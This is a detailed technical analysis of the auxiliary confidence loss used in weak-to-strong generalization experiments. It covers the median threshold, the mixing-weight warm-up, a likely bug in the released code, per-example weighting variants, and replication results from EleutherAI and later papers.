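*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports negative results with "confidence losses" when the training data was highly imbalanced or when the balancing was left out. This remark follows a description of two other penalties, the entropy penalty and −(f − 0.5)², which rewards distance from 0.5, so it may not apply to the hardened version. With all three, though, predictions can collapse into one class if nothing enforces a balance.

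Burns and colleagues give no figures for either observation. The two are consistent if most students never drift far towards one class and a few drift badly. In that case the rule mainly protects against the bad cases, but it makes about 7% of the targets wrong in every run.

### The published code uses the weak labels

The code that Burns and colleagues released sets the threshold from the average weak label in each batch, instead of splitting the batch in half. If the average label for class 1 is 0.6, the function `logconf_loss_fn` sets the threshold at the 0.6 quantile of the student's class 0 probabilities, the value that about 60% of them fall below. The examples below it get a hardened prediction of 1, and these are roughly the 60% that the student ranks as most likely to be class 1. This is close to what the footnote recommends for unbalanced data.

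In the batch of eight, if the weak labels average 0.5, four examples get a 1 and the threshold is 0.58, as before. If they average 0.625, five examples get a 1, the threshold falls to about 0.52, and the example at 0.55 becomes a 1 again.

Following the weak labels also accounts for some of the variation between batches, because batches with more class 1 examples tend to have higher weak labels. How much this helps depends on the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the examples labeled 0.7 belong to class 1. Suppose the labels are calibrated and every label is either 0.7 or 0.3, so the supervisor is 70% accurate. The gap between the quota and the true class 1 count then has a variance of 32 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 6.7, compared with 8 for a fixed half. A student with a perfect ranking gets about 2.1 targets wrong on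 average instead of 2.2, which is almost no gain. With labels of 0.9 and 0.1, it gets about 1.4 wrong.

However, the quota inherits any bias the supervisor has toward one class. If the weak labels on balanced data average 0.65, the threshold assigns 65% of each batch to class 1, so at least 15% of the hardened targets are wrongly in class 1. The loss is meant to remove this kind of systematic supervisor error. Always splitting the batch in half avoids the error, but only because the developers already know that the classes are balanced. Burns and colleagues knew this because they had balanced the datasets with the true labels. Someone who has only weak labels would have to estimate the split from them, as the code does, or use outside knowledge.

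It is unclear how closely the code matches the paper's experiments. According to its documentation, the code is not well tested and does not use exactly the same settings. It also warms up the mixing weight differently.

Training programs often save memory by processing a batch in small pieces and adding up the gradients. A rule that depends on the whole batch delays the gradient calculation, and here the code has to collect the student's outputs for all 32 examples before it can set the threshold and calculate any gradient. Burns and colleagues count independence from the rest of the batch as an advantage of their alternative loss, which multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities.

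EleutherAI's replication with smaller open models avoids this. Its program processes one example at a time and updates the weights after every 32. It sets t to the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions, so it needs to store only 32 numbers. Some of those predictions can come from before the latest weight update, and an individual batch need not split exactly in half. As long as the student changes slowly, about half of the hardened predictions are still 1 over many batches, so the method still assumes balanced classes. The threshold also still has sampling noise, because it is computed from only 32 examples.

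### Not a filter for confident predictions

The terms "confidence loss" and "threshold" are easy to misunderstand. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) correctly states that t is adjusted so that half of the batch lies above it, but explains this as a way of ensuring that "only sufficiently confident predictions are considered for hardening". A footnote likewise describes t as a confidence threshold that determines whether to harden a prediction at all.

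Burns and colleagues convert every prediction to a hard label. Because f is the probability of class 1, a low value can mean high confidence in class 0. In the batch of eight, the prediction of 0.35 is below the threshold, but it is further from 0.5 than the prediction of 0.61, which is above the threshold.

A real confidence filter would look at the distance from 0.5. The table applies one that keeps the more confident half of the batch.

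| Student's probability for class 1 | Fixed threshold, 0.5 | Median threshold, 0.58 | Filter on distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0 | no hardened target |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0 | no hardened target |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | no hardened target |
| 0.61 | 1 | 1 | no hardened target |
| 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With such a filter, the student would train on the weak labels alone for the four examples nearest 0.5. Hardening affects these examples most, so the loss would have much less effect. It would also avoid most of the errors from uneven batches, which fall in the same region. But it would no longer protect against collapse, since three of the four remaining targets are 1 and nothing stops all of them from becoming 1 as the student drifts.

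Taking Xu and colleagues' description literally gives an even worse result. If only predictions with f above t were hardened, they would all become 1. The second term of the loss would then push only towards class 1, so the rule would cause collapse instead of preventing it.

Other methods in this literature do select examples by confidence. Xu and colleagues propose a loss that applies reverse cross-entropy to examples whose weak labels are close to 0.5 and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. They set the cut-off distance from 0.5 before training so that a chosen share of the examples, between 5% and 30%, falls below it. This cut-off depends on the supervisor's confidence and stays the same throughout training, whereas t depends on the student's predictions and changes with every batch.

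Burns and colleagues tried training the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Selecting within each class keeps the training set balanced according to the supervisor's labels, so this method also imposes a class prior, through the choice of examples.

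EleutherAI tested the opposite filter, a "confidence-window" loss that applies cross-entropy to the weak labels but drops every example on which the student's probability is too far from 0.5. EleutherAI set the limit from the median confidence of the weak labels. Once the student is sure of an answer, the weak label can no longer change it directly. The auxiliary confidence loss instead keeps these examples and uses the student's answer as part of their target. The window loss did not convincingly beat plain cross-entropy.

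## The mixing weight and its warm-up

Burns and colleagues start the mixing weight α at 0 and raise it linearly over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all the others. If s is the share of training that the student has completed, the schedule is

α(s) = α_max · min(1, s / 0.2)

The text students make two passes through the weakly labeled examples, so the warm-up ends 40% of the way through the first pass, and α is already at its maximum when they first see the remaining 60% of the examples.

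The appendix gives these numbers without comparing them to alternatives. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so they did not fit the schedule to GPT-4 itself. Both maximums are at least 0.5, though, the value at which the loss starts to treat disagreements between student and supervisor differently.

### When an answer sustains itself

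On a single example, the student keeps its answer if the blended target falls on the same side of 0.5 as that answer. With the threshold t at 0.5 and an answer of class 1, the target is

target = α + (1 − α) · f_w

The answer therefore sustains itself if the weak label meets the condition

f_w > (0.5 − α) / (1 − α)

With a weak label of 0.2 and a hardened student prediction of 1, the target is 0.36 at α = 0.2, 0.6 at α = 0.5 and 0.8 at α = 0.75, so the student keeps its answer only at the two higher weights.

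The right-hand side of the condition falls from 0.5 at α = 0, which is ordinary training, to 0 at α = 0.5. From α = 0.5 upward, the label for an example cannot overturn the student's answer to it. (A label of exactly 0 would produce a tie at α = 0.5, but a sigmoid never quite outputs 0.) By symmetry, an answer of class 0 sustains itself when f_w is below 0.5 / (1 − α), which is true of every label once α reaches 0.5.

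In naive finetuning, the student's probability settles at f = f_w wherever it starts. When α is 0.5 or more, it has two possible resting points. With a weak label of 0.2 and α = 0.75, the student settles at 0.8 if it starts on the class 1 side and at 0.05 if it starts on the class 0 side. Changing the weak label shifts these two points only a little.

Reed and colleagues used fixed weights well below this region. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) restates them as 0.2 for hard bootstrapping and 0.05 for soft. At α = 0.2, the mixed target can favor the student's answer over a contrary label only if the label is between 0.375 and 0.625.

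During the warm-up, α passes through all these values in turn, so the table shows when a weak label that favors class 0 can no longer overturn a student's answer of class 1.

| Weak label | Value of α at which the answer sustains itself | Share of training completed, maximum 0.5 | Share of training completed, maximum 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 11.4% | 7.6% |
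| 0.20 | 0.375 | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 18.9% | 12.6% |
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 20.0% | 13.3% |

Hesitant labels lose the ability to overturn the student early in the warm-up, while confident labels keep it until α approaches 0.5. Before that point, the loss gives more influence to the labels the supervisor was surer of, even though α is the same for every example. The largest students, whose α rises to 0.75, reach 0.5 after about 13% of training.

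These figures assume a threshold of 0.5. If the threshold t is the batch median instead, a class 1 answer sustains itself when its target exceeds t. All class 1 answers are therefore safe once α reaches t, and all class 0 answers are safe once α reaches 1 − t. In the batch of eight from the previous section, t was 0.58, so a maximum α of 0.5 protects every class 0 answer, but a label below 0.16 can still flip a class 1 answer. A maximum of 0.75 protects both classes as long as the median is between 0.25 and 0.75.

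The higher maximum also moves the student further from the boundary. With a weak label of 0.2, a student that keeps its answer settles at a probability of 0.6 when α is 0.5 and at 0.8 when α is 0.75. These are 0.41 and 1.39 on the logit scale, so flipping the second answer takes a shift more than three times as large.

### Labels on other examples still count

Something has to cause such a shift, and the example's own label cannot. The argument so far treats each example as if the student could adjust its answer to that example alone. In a neural network all examples share the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so an update for one example changes the predictions on others. For a small step with learning rate η, the logit of example i changes by approximately

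Δz_i = η · Σ_j K_ij · (target_j − f_j)

The sum runs over the examples in the batch. K_ij is large when the same parameter changes raise the logits of both i and j, which is typical for similar examples. The condition derived above concerns only the term with j = i.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the student wrongly gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 on an example whose weak label is 0.2. The target is then 0.6, so the example's own term is zero and doesn't correct the answer. Suppose there are also five similar examples with weak labels of 0.2, which the student correctly places in class 0 with a probability of 0.4 for class 1. Their targets are 0.1, so each contributes a term of −0.3. If K is half as large for these neighbors as for the example itself, their combined contribution is 5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.75. Once the wrong prediction has fallen to 0.55, its own term is only 0.05 in the opposite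 direction, so the prediction can keep falling below 0.5. The hardened prediction then becomes 0, the target drops to 0.1, and the example's own term also lowers the prediction.

The same mechanism can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the student's accuracy on a group of similar examples matters more than its answer on any one of them. Suppose again that the supervisor mislabels every sarcastic film review. If the student classifies most of these reviews correctly when α reaches 0.5, most of their targets favour the correct label, and training on them pulls the student towards the correct label on the rest. If it gets most of them wrong, the pull is towards the wrong label.

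### Starting too early or too late

At the start of finetuning, the student's answers carry little information about the task, since they may only reflect which of the two digits the pretrained model favors. The student has to learn from the weak labels which question it should answer, and these labels make up almost all of the target while α is near 0.

The warm-up prevents a problem at the first update in the published code. The code sets the weights of the student's output layer to zero, so the student initially gives every example a probability of exactly 0.5. All 32 predictions in the batch equal the threshold, and the code assigns ties to class 0. If α were 0.5 at this step, every target would be half the weak label and therefore below 0.5, and the update would push the student towards class 0 on all examples. Because α starts at 0, the hardened predictions don't affect the first update.

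As a rough calculation, suppose that examples do not influence each other, that the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and that α jumps to 0.5 or more at some point in training. If 60% of the student's answers are right then, the student stays at 60%, although naive finetuning would have taken it to 70%. If 80% are right, it stays at 80% and beats its supervisor. In practice, examples share parameters, which softens both results, but α should still reach 0.5 only once the student is more accurate than its labels.

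A warm-up can also be too long. In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. They saw the same kind of overfitting in the text tasks. Once the student has adopted the supervisor's mistakes as its own answers, the auxiliary loss strengthens them. So α has to cross 0.5 after the student has learned the task and before it has learned the supervisor's errors. A warm-up that ends 40% of the way through the first epoch seems a reasonable guess for large gaps, though the best moment probably differs between datasets and model sizes.

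Without true labels, a developer cannot tell when accuracy peaks. On the text tasks, Burns and colleagues used agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, although this check favors students that copy the supervisor. With the confidence loss, the check might select a student from the warm-up period, before α has had its full effect, because the student disagrees with the supervisor more often later in training.

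### The warm-up in the published code

The code that Burns and colleagues released uses a different schedule. Its default maximum is 0.5 and its default warm-up covers the first 10% of training, half as long as in the paper. The rule inside `logconf_loss_fn` is

coefficient = 0.5 × s, if s is at most 0.1
coefficient = 0.5, if s is greater than 0.1

A linear warm-up would divide s by the warm-up length, 0.1, so that the coefficient reached 0.5 at the end. The code omits this division, so the coefficient climbs only to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5 in a single step. This is probably an oversight, since the setting is called `warmup_frac` and a tenfold jump defeats the purpose of a warm-up.

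With 10,000 weakly labeled examples, two epochs and batches of 32, a run has 625 updates. For the first 63, the mixing weight is below 0.05 and a student's answer of class 1 can stand only if the weak label is above about 0.47, so training is practically naive finetuning. From the next update on, no label can overturn the student's answer on its own example when t is 0.5. This removes the period in which hesitant labels lose their influence before confident ones do.

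The warm-up takes up the first 10% of the updates but accounts for about 20% of the summed learning rate, because by default the code lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve from its full value at the start to zero at the end. The student therefore gets a good deal of training on the weak labels before the jump, although it has seen only 20% of the examples, once each.

The training scripts have no option for setting the maximum or the warm-up length. They create the loss with its default values, so even the largest model on the code's list, with 72 billion parameters, trains with a maximum of 0.5. Using 0.75 requires editing the code. The documentation still reports results qualitatively similar to the paper's for large gaps in model size and several random seeds. If that is right, a smooth ramp is not essential, and a period of nearly naive finetuning followed by a jump works about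 as well.

The difference matters when comparing methods. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the original implementation of the confidence loss as a baseline. In its text experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervises an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervises a 7-billion-parameter one. Unless the experimenters changed the released code's defaults, a baseline like this uses the abrupt schedule and the lower maximum.

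### Weights fitted to each example

A single α treats good and bad labels the same. Arazo and colleagues object that a fixed weight does not stop a network from fitting wrong labels, and that a small one limits how far the loss can correct them. They set each example's mixing weight to the estimated probability that its label is wrong.

Their estimate relies on timing. A neural network tends to fit correct labels before it fits random ones, so early in training the mislabeled examples have higher cross-entropy losses. After each epoch, Arazo and colleagues rescale the losses of all examples to lie between 0 and 1 and fit a mixture of two beta distributions to them. A beta distribution is a flexible curve on that interval that can be symmetric or lean to one side. One of the two curves describes the examples with low losses, presumably correct, and the other the examples with high losses.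 For an example with loss ℓ_i, the weight w_i is the probability that it belongs to the second group. The loss is then hard bootstrapping with w_i in place of α:

L = −Σ_i Σ_k [(1 − w_i) · y_ik + w_i · z_ik] · ln h_ik

Here y_ik is 1 for the labeled class, z_ik is 1 for the class the network predicts, and h_ik is the network's probability for class k. When the label and the prediction differ, the prediction gets the larger share of the target if w_i exceeds 0.5. The condition for a self-sustaining answer is therefore the same as before, but only examples with suspicious labels meet it. The other labels keep their full corrective effect on the network throughout training.

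They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels of 80% of the training images with random ones. Some random labels matched the true class, so about 72% of the labels were wrong. The table gives the accuracy on images with correct labels.

| Loss | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 67.8% | 25.3% |
| Hard bootstrapping, fixed weight of 0.2 | 68.0% | 25.7% |
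| Soft bootstrapping, weight per example | 67.8% | 27.8% |
| Hard bootstrapping, weight per example | 71.7% | 64.2% |

The network first learns the classes and then memorizes the wrong labels. A fixed weight of 0.2 does almost nothing to stop this, consistent with the condition above, because 0.2 is too small to protect any answer against a hard label. Per-example weights prevent most of the damage, but only in the hard version, and their advantage shrinks as the labels improve. With half the labels replaced, last-epoch accuracy was 56.4% with the fixed weight and 65.0% with per-example weights. With no labels replaced, per-example weights lowered accuracy by about a point, from 93.8% to 92.9%.

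Arazo and colleagues also needed a delay and a safeguard against collapse. In their longer runs of 300 epochs, they switched bootstrapping on at epoch 105. They combined it with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Because so many targets came from the network's own predictions, the network could lower the loss by assigning every image to the same class. To prevent this, they penalized average predictions that strayed from equal class proportions. The median threshold serves the same purpose for Burns and colleagues. With 80% of the labels replaced, this combination reached 86.6% accuracy in the last epoch, compared with 46.7% for mixup alone.

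With 90% of the labels replaced, the same combination fell to 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Arazo and colleagues attribute such failures to the large swings in the loss that hard targets cause when the labels are very bad. Part of their remedy is another kind of warm-up, which starts with the network's probabilities as targets and gradually sharpens them until they are practically hard at epoch 200. Along with a change in how mixup blends suspicious images, this brought the last-epoch accuracy to 68.7%, compared with 50.0% for the same setup with hard targets from the start. With 80% of the labels replaced, the gradual version was slightly worse than the hard one. Burns and colleagues keep the target hard throughout and raise its weight, which is simpler but gives the student's uncertain early answers the same weight as its confident ones.

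The noise model probably would not transfer to weak supervision. It detects random errors because networks learn them slowly, but a weak supervisor's errors follow patterns that a student can learn quickly. Arazo and colleagues had this problem on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photos in which most wrong labels name a similar-looking garment. Their method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for ordinary cross-entropy and 72.23% for the best earlier method. They observed that a pretrained network easily fitted the wrong labels within one epoch of finetuning, which left the noise model little evidence for telling them apart from correct ones. A strong student is also a pretrained network in its first epochs of finetuning, so it may fit its supervisor's errors just as quickly.

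Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, set the weight from the student's confidence instead. Their formula replaces α with

β(x) = exp(CE(f, f̂)) / [exp(CE(f, f̂)) + exp(CE(f, f̂_w))]

where f̂ is the student's own hard label and f̂_w is the supervisor's. It becomes much simpler after one substitution. The cross-entropy against a hard label is −ln p, where p is the student's probability for the class that the label names, and the exponential of −ln p is 1/p. Writing p_s for the student's probability for its own choice and p_w for its probability for the supervisor's choice gives

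β = p_w / (p_s + p_w)

If the two models agree, p_s and p_w are equal and β is 0.5. If they disagree, p_w is smaller and β is below 0.5. A student that assigns 0.7 to its own answer and 0.3 to the supervisor's gets a β of 0.3, and one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 gets a β of 0.1. The more confidently the student disagrees, the less weight its own answer gets. Yet Guo and colleagues explain the formula as a way for the strong model to prioritize its own predictions when it is confident. Swapping the two terms in the numerator gives p_s / (p_s + p_w), which fits that explanation, so the printed formula may contain an error.

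The printed and swapped formulas for β behave very differently in a two-class task. Suppose the student favours class 1, the weak label is below 0.5, and the training code recomputes β at every step and treats it as a constant in the gradient. With the printed formula, the gradient on the logit is f · (2 − f_w) − 1, which is zero at f = 1 / (2 − f_w). For a weak label of 0.2 the student settles at 0.56, so the printed formula leaves a student that disagrees with the weak label close to undecided. With the swapped formula, the gradient is −(1 − f) · f_w, which is always negative and pushes the student towards certainty in class 1 from the first step. The swapped formula would therefore need a warm-up even more than the fixed weight does.

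In these experiments, image classifiers learned from the predictions of weaker classifiers. The table shows four cases in which the student had no true labels. "Plain distillation" means training on the supervisor's predictions alone, which corresponds to naive finetuning.

| Data and student | Supervisor | Plain distillation | Fixed α | Weight per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 66.85% | 73.32% | 74.48% | 74.67% |
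| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 72.40% | 76.45% | 76.37% | 76.66% |
| ImageNet, pretrained ViT-B | 80.36% | 82.32% | 82.38% | 82.51% |
| iNaturalist, pretrained ViT-B | 67.42% | 71.57% | 71.73% | 71.99% |

The last two rows are closest to the weak-to-strong experiment, because the student had learned from images without labels before finetuning. The same student reached 83.53% on ImageNet when trained on true labels. With this as the ceiling, the PGR is 0.62 for plain distillation, 0.64 for the fixed weight and 0.68 for the per-example weight. Both weights improve slightly on plain distillation, which already works well.

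Guo and colleagues make a stronger case on robustness. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 and their own method's temperature, which softens the predictions, from 0.1 to 8, and the fixed-weight results fluctuated more. On CIFAR-10 with simulated label errors, the fixed-weight loss left the student about one point below a student trained without a supervisor (92.60% compared with 93.69%, and 95.10% compared with 96.13%), whereas the adaptive version matched it. Setting α well requires true labels, which are missing in the situation that the weak-to-strong experiment imitates, so a method that is less sensitive to its settings is useful there.

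For language models, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in effect sets α to either 1 or 0 for each example. It trains a classifier to recognize questions the strong model can answer by itself, uses the model's own answers as labels for those (α = 1), and keeps the weak labels for the rest (α = 0). *Trust Functions* also treats deciding when to trust the weak teacher as a learning problem.

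*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) uses the supervisor's own answers to judge which labels are reliable. It asks the weak model each question in several wordings, measures how much the answers vary, and drops the uncertain labels or gives them less weight. It reports better results than its baselines on four datasets. This can catch labels that the supervisor more or less guessed, but a supervisor that misreads sarcasm will probably give the same wrong answer to every wording, so its label will look reliable.

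## How much the loss gains on text classification

Burns and colleagues compared the confidence loss with naive finetuning on all 22 text datasets, pairing supervisors and students of many sizes from the GPT-4 series. For each pair of models, they report the median across the datasets.

The datasets cover reading comprehension (BoolQ, DREAM), science questions (SciQ, OpenBookQA), moral judgments (four parts of the ETHICS benchmark), grammar (CoLA), sentiment (SST-2) and other subjects. The plots label them only by number, for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell which subjects the loss fails on. The settings were tuned on datasets 5 to 12, without GPT-4, so a gain on the other 14 datasets or with GPT-4 cannot come from fitting the settings to those cases.

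### Results by size of gap

Naive finetuning already works fairly well on text. Nearly every student beat its supervisor, and PGR rose with the size of both models. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The paper plots accuracies without printing the numbers, but suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. Then a PGR of 0.25 means 67.5% accuracy and a PGR of 0.8 means 84%, so the loss would cut the student's errors by about half. On many datasets the student came close to its ceiling even with the smallest supervisors. Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor performs close to the level of GPT-3.5.

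The weak-to-strong paper gives different figures for the baseline in different places. According to the introduction, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half of the performance gap with naive finetuning and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. The results section gives "about 25%" and "nearly 80%" for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. An appendix gives averages of around 0.2 and 0.8, which supports the lower baseline, so the gain is probably about 55 points of PGR rather than the 30 implied by the introduction.

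Half of the datasets can also lie below the median, and the difference between two medians need not equal the change on a typical dataset. However, Burns and colleagues report dramatic improvements on most datasets, so the gain does not depend on a few.

The loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students. It also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where the gap between supervisor and student was small, and on some with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse even when trained on true labels.

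Simple arithmetic explains why the gap matters. In a two-class task, whenever the student and the supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let d be the share of questions on which they disagree, and r the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. Then

student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = d · r − d · (1 − r) = d · (2r − 1)

r = 0.5 + (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (2d)

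Suppose the student is two points more accurate than the supervisor and they disagree on 10% of the questions. Then r is 0.6, so four in ten of the student answers that the loss reinforces against the label are wrong. If the student is 20 points ahead and they disagree on 30% of the questions, r is 0.83. The accuracy that matters is the student's around the time α reaches 0.5, which may differ from its final accuracy. By either measure, the loss can gain little when the student is barely more accurate than its supervisor.

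### Prompting with weak labels

Besides naive finetuning, the loss has to beat few-shot prompting, in which a large language model learns a task from a few labeled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven of the datasets. For SciQ, for instance, they told the model that a science question and an answer would follow and asked it to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

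Prompting with five correctly labeled examples did poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. Accuracy fell when the weak supervisor supplied the labels, but the largest students still did at least as well as with naive finetuning. The confidence loss generally beat both.

So a very large model can already easily access much of the knowledge it needs, and naive finetuning on weak labels loses some of that advantage. Another experiment, on part of the datasets, supports this. The team finetuned students on weak labels, froze them and trained a linear classifier on their activations with true labels. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, noticeably higher than the students' own answers. Finetuning on true labels gave 82%, and a linear classifier on the original pretrained model gave 72%. Training on weak labels had therefore made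 the true classes easier to separate in the students' activations, even though their answers still repeated many of the supervisor's mistakes. The classifier needs true labels, so it can't replace the loss, but its accuracy shows that the students' answers had room to improve.

Burns and colleagues suspect that these comparisons make prompting look better than it is, because the pretraining data probably contained questions like those in the tests. On tasks absent from that data, performance would presumably drop more with prompting than with finetuning. The confidence loss might also help less, since it relies on the student's own answers being good.

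### What the design leaves unseparated

The maximum mixing weight was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. The largest students also gained the most, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the weight. A higher weight plausibly matters, because a student that keeps its answer against a contrary label also becomes more confident in it. Separating the two effects would require training the largest students at 0.5 and some smaller ones at 0.75, and the team reports no such runs.

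The measured gain also includes any benefit from knowing the class balance. The median threshold works because half of the examples belong to each class. Naive finetuning does not use this fact, although it easily could, by ranking the test questions by the student's probability and assigning the top half to class 1. This alone would raise accuracy for a student that leans towards one class. Burns and colleagues found that balancing mostly had a small or neutral effect within the confidence loss, which suggests that the class balance is not the main source of the gain. However, they did not give naive finetuning the same information.

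Part of the gain also depends on when training stops. At large gaps, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones would have raised PGR by about 15 points for naive finetuning and about 5 points for the confidence loss.

### The alternatives that did less well

The hardened loss was the most successful of about a dozen ideas for text classification. Burns and colleagues describe the others as preliminary experiments and warn that they did not fully tune each one.

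Two of them reward confidence without rounding: the entropy penalty and the squared term −(f − 0.5)². Both helped in early experiments with linear probing, in which only a new last layer learns and the rest of the model stays frozen. In full finetuning they generally did less well than the hardened loss. The derivative of the squared term shows one possible reason. The pull it adds towards the student's own class is

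2 · |f − 0.5| · f · (1 − f)

The squared term's pull on the student is zero at f = 0.5 and peaks at about 0.096 when f is near 0.79 or 0.21. By comparison, the hardened target pulls with a strength of 0.49 on a student at 0.51, and a confident contrary label can pull with a strength close to 1. Unless the squared term has a very large weight, it is too weak to keep a student from changing its answer.

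The product loss, which multiplies the student's and the supervisor's probabilities to form the target, beat naive finetuning on two datasets but did not beat the hardened loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no boost. The geometric mean averages the two logits instead of adding them, so the student's logit stops changing only when it equals the supervisor's, as in naive finetuning.

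The team also tried generalized cross-entropy, a loss that Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 for noisy labels. For a hard label, with p as the student's probability for the labeled class, it is

L_q = (1 − p^q) / q

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The size of its gradient on the logit is p^q · (1 − p), compared with 1 − p for cross-entropy. If the student gives the labeled class a probability of 0.1 and q is 0.7, the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.18. The student therefore pays less attention to labels it finds implausible, but the loss never pushes it away from them. Burns and colleagues found no improvement over cross-entropy.

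The product loss and generalized cross-entropy both weaken the pull of a label that disagrees with the model's prediction, while the hardened loss can reverse it. This may be why only the hardened loss gave large gains, but the experiments are too preliminary to confirm this.

Several methods that leave the loss unchanged did not beat naive finetuning either. They included stronger weight decay and dropout, updating only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), averaging the weights during training, and requiring the student to give the same answer to a rephrased question. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the student worse at copying them, especially early in training, but did not improve its final accuracy. Bootstrapping with intermediate models, in which each model labels data for the next larger one, brought only small improvements on text.

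Picking the best of a dozen methods tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage, because which one wins depends partly on luck. The held-out datasets and model limit this problem, but they don't measure how much better some of the rejected methods might have done with equal tuning.

### EleutherAI's replication

In 2024, EleutherAI tested the loss with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The team used the same 22 datasets, a second version of SciQ without its supporting passages, and two additions, 25 in all. Every model scored almost perfectly on OpenBookQA and three datasets from ETHICS, so the comparison used the other 21. Students trained with LoRA for up to three epochs, and α had a maximum of 0.5.

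Naive finetuning and the confidence loss both produced students that beat their supervisor, and the confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI ran two one-sided tests on the difference. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its spread, gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and two-sided tests, which also allow for the loss doing harm, would double both values.

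A simple count of wins looks more favorable. If each loss were equally likely to win on any dataset, the chance of at least 16 wins in 21 would be

[C(21, 16) + C(21, 17) + … + C(21, 21)] / 2^21 ≈ 0.013

The count of wins is statistically significant, but the tests that weigh the size of each difference are not, so the five defeats were probably larger, on the whole, than the typical win. The confidence loss seems to help a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few. This interpretation rests on only three p-values, and the count ignores how much the result on each dataset matters.

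EleutherAI's replication also uses a different measure. It computes PGR from the ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random class 1 example above a random class 0 example. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not change if a student leans towards one class or grows more confident without reordering the examples. The median threshold is meant to correct such a lean. If the loss raises accuracy partly by moving the cutoff between the classes, AUC does not measure that part of the gain.

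EleutherAI's version of the entropy penalty did not convincingly beat plain cross-entropy, and neither did its confidence-window loss. EleutherAI also tried what it calls strong-to-strong training, in which a finished student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy of the model learns from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement over plain cross-entropy. Simple classifiers trained on Llama 3's activations did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, whether they replaced the weak labels, filtered them or answered the test questions directly. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything a model of this size knows about these tasks.

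The team did not expect a large effect, because its two models are too close in size. It assumed that pretraining compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, which holds when training text grows in proportion to model size. If GPT-4 has 2 trillion parameters, which is a guess, Llama 3 8B used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the supervisor used about 1/250 of its student's. At about these compute levels in the OpenAI plots, the confidence loss and naive finetuning give much the same results. The replication therefore tests the loss fairly at small gaps, where the original also found little benefit, but it is a poor test of the headline result.

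### The loss as a baseline in later work

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives the most detailed public figures. In its experiments, GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters) and Qwen-1.8B each supervise Qwen-14B on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA. The experiments use OpenAI's training code with its default settings, so the loss has a maximum weight of 0.5 and the abrupt warm-up. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, with the PGR in brackets.

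| Supervisor and dataset | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Product loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 (0.46) | 82.2 (0.61) | 81.6 (0.59) | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 (0.04) | 62.2 (−0.11) | 61.0 (−0.16) | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 (0.21) | 73.4 (0.27) | 73.4 (0.28) | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 (0.45) | 89.5 (0.59) | 89.4 (0.58) | 93.4 |
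| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 (0.18) | 82.5 (0.33) | 82.5 (0.32) | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 (0.21) | 81.3 (0.21) | 83.0 (0.36) | 89.7 |

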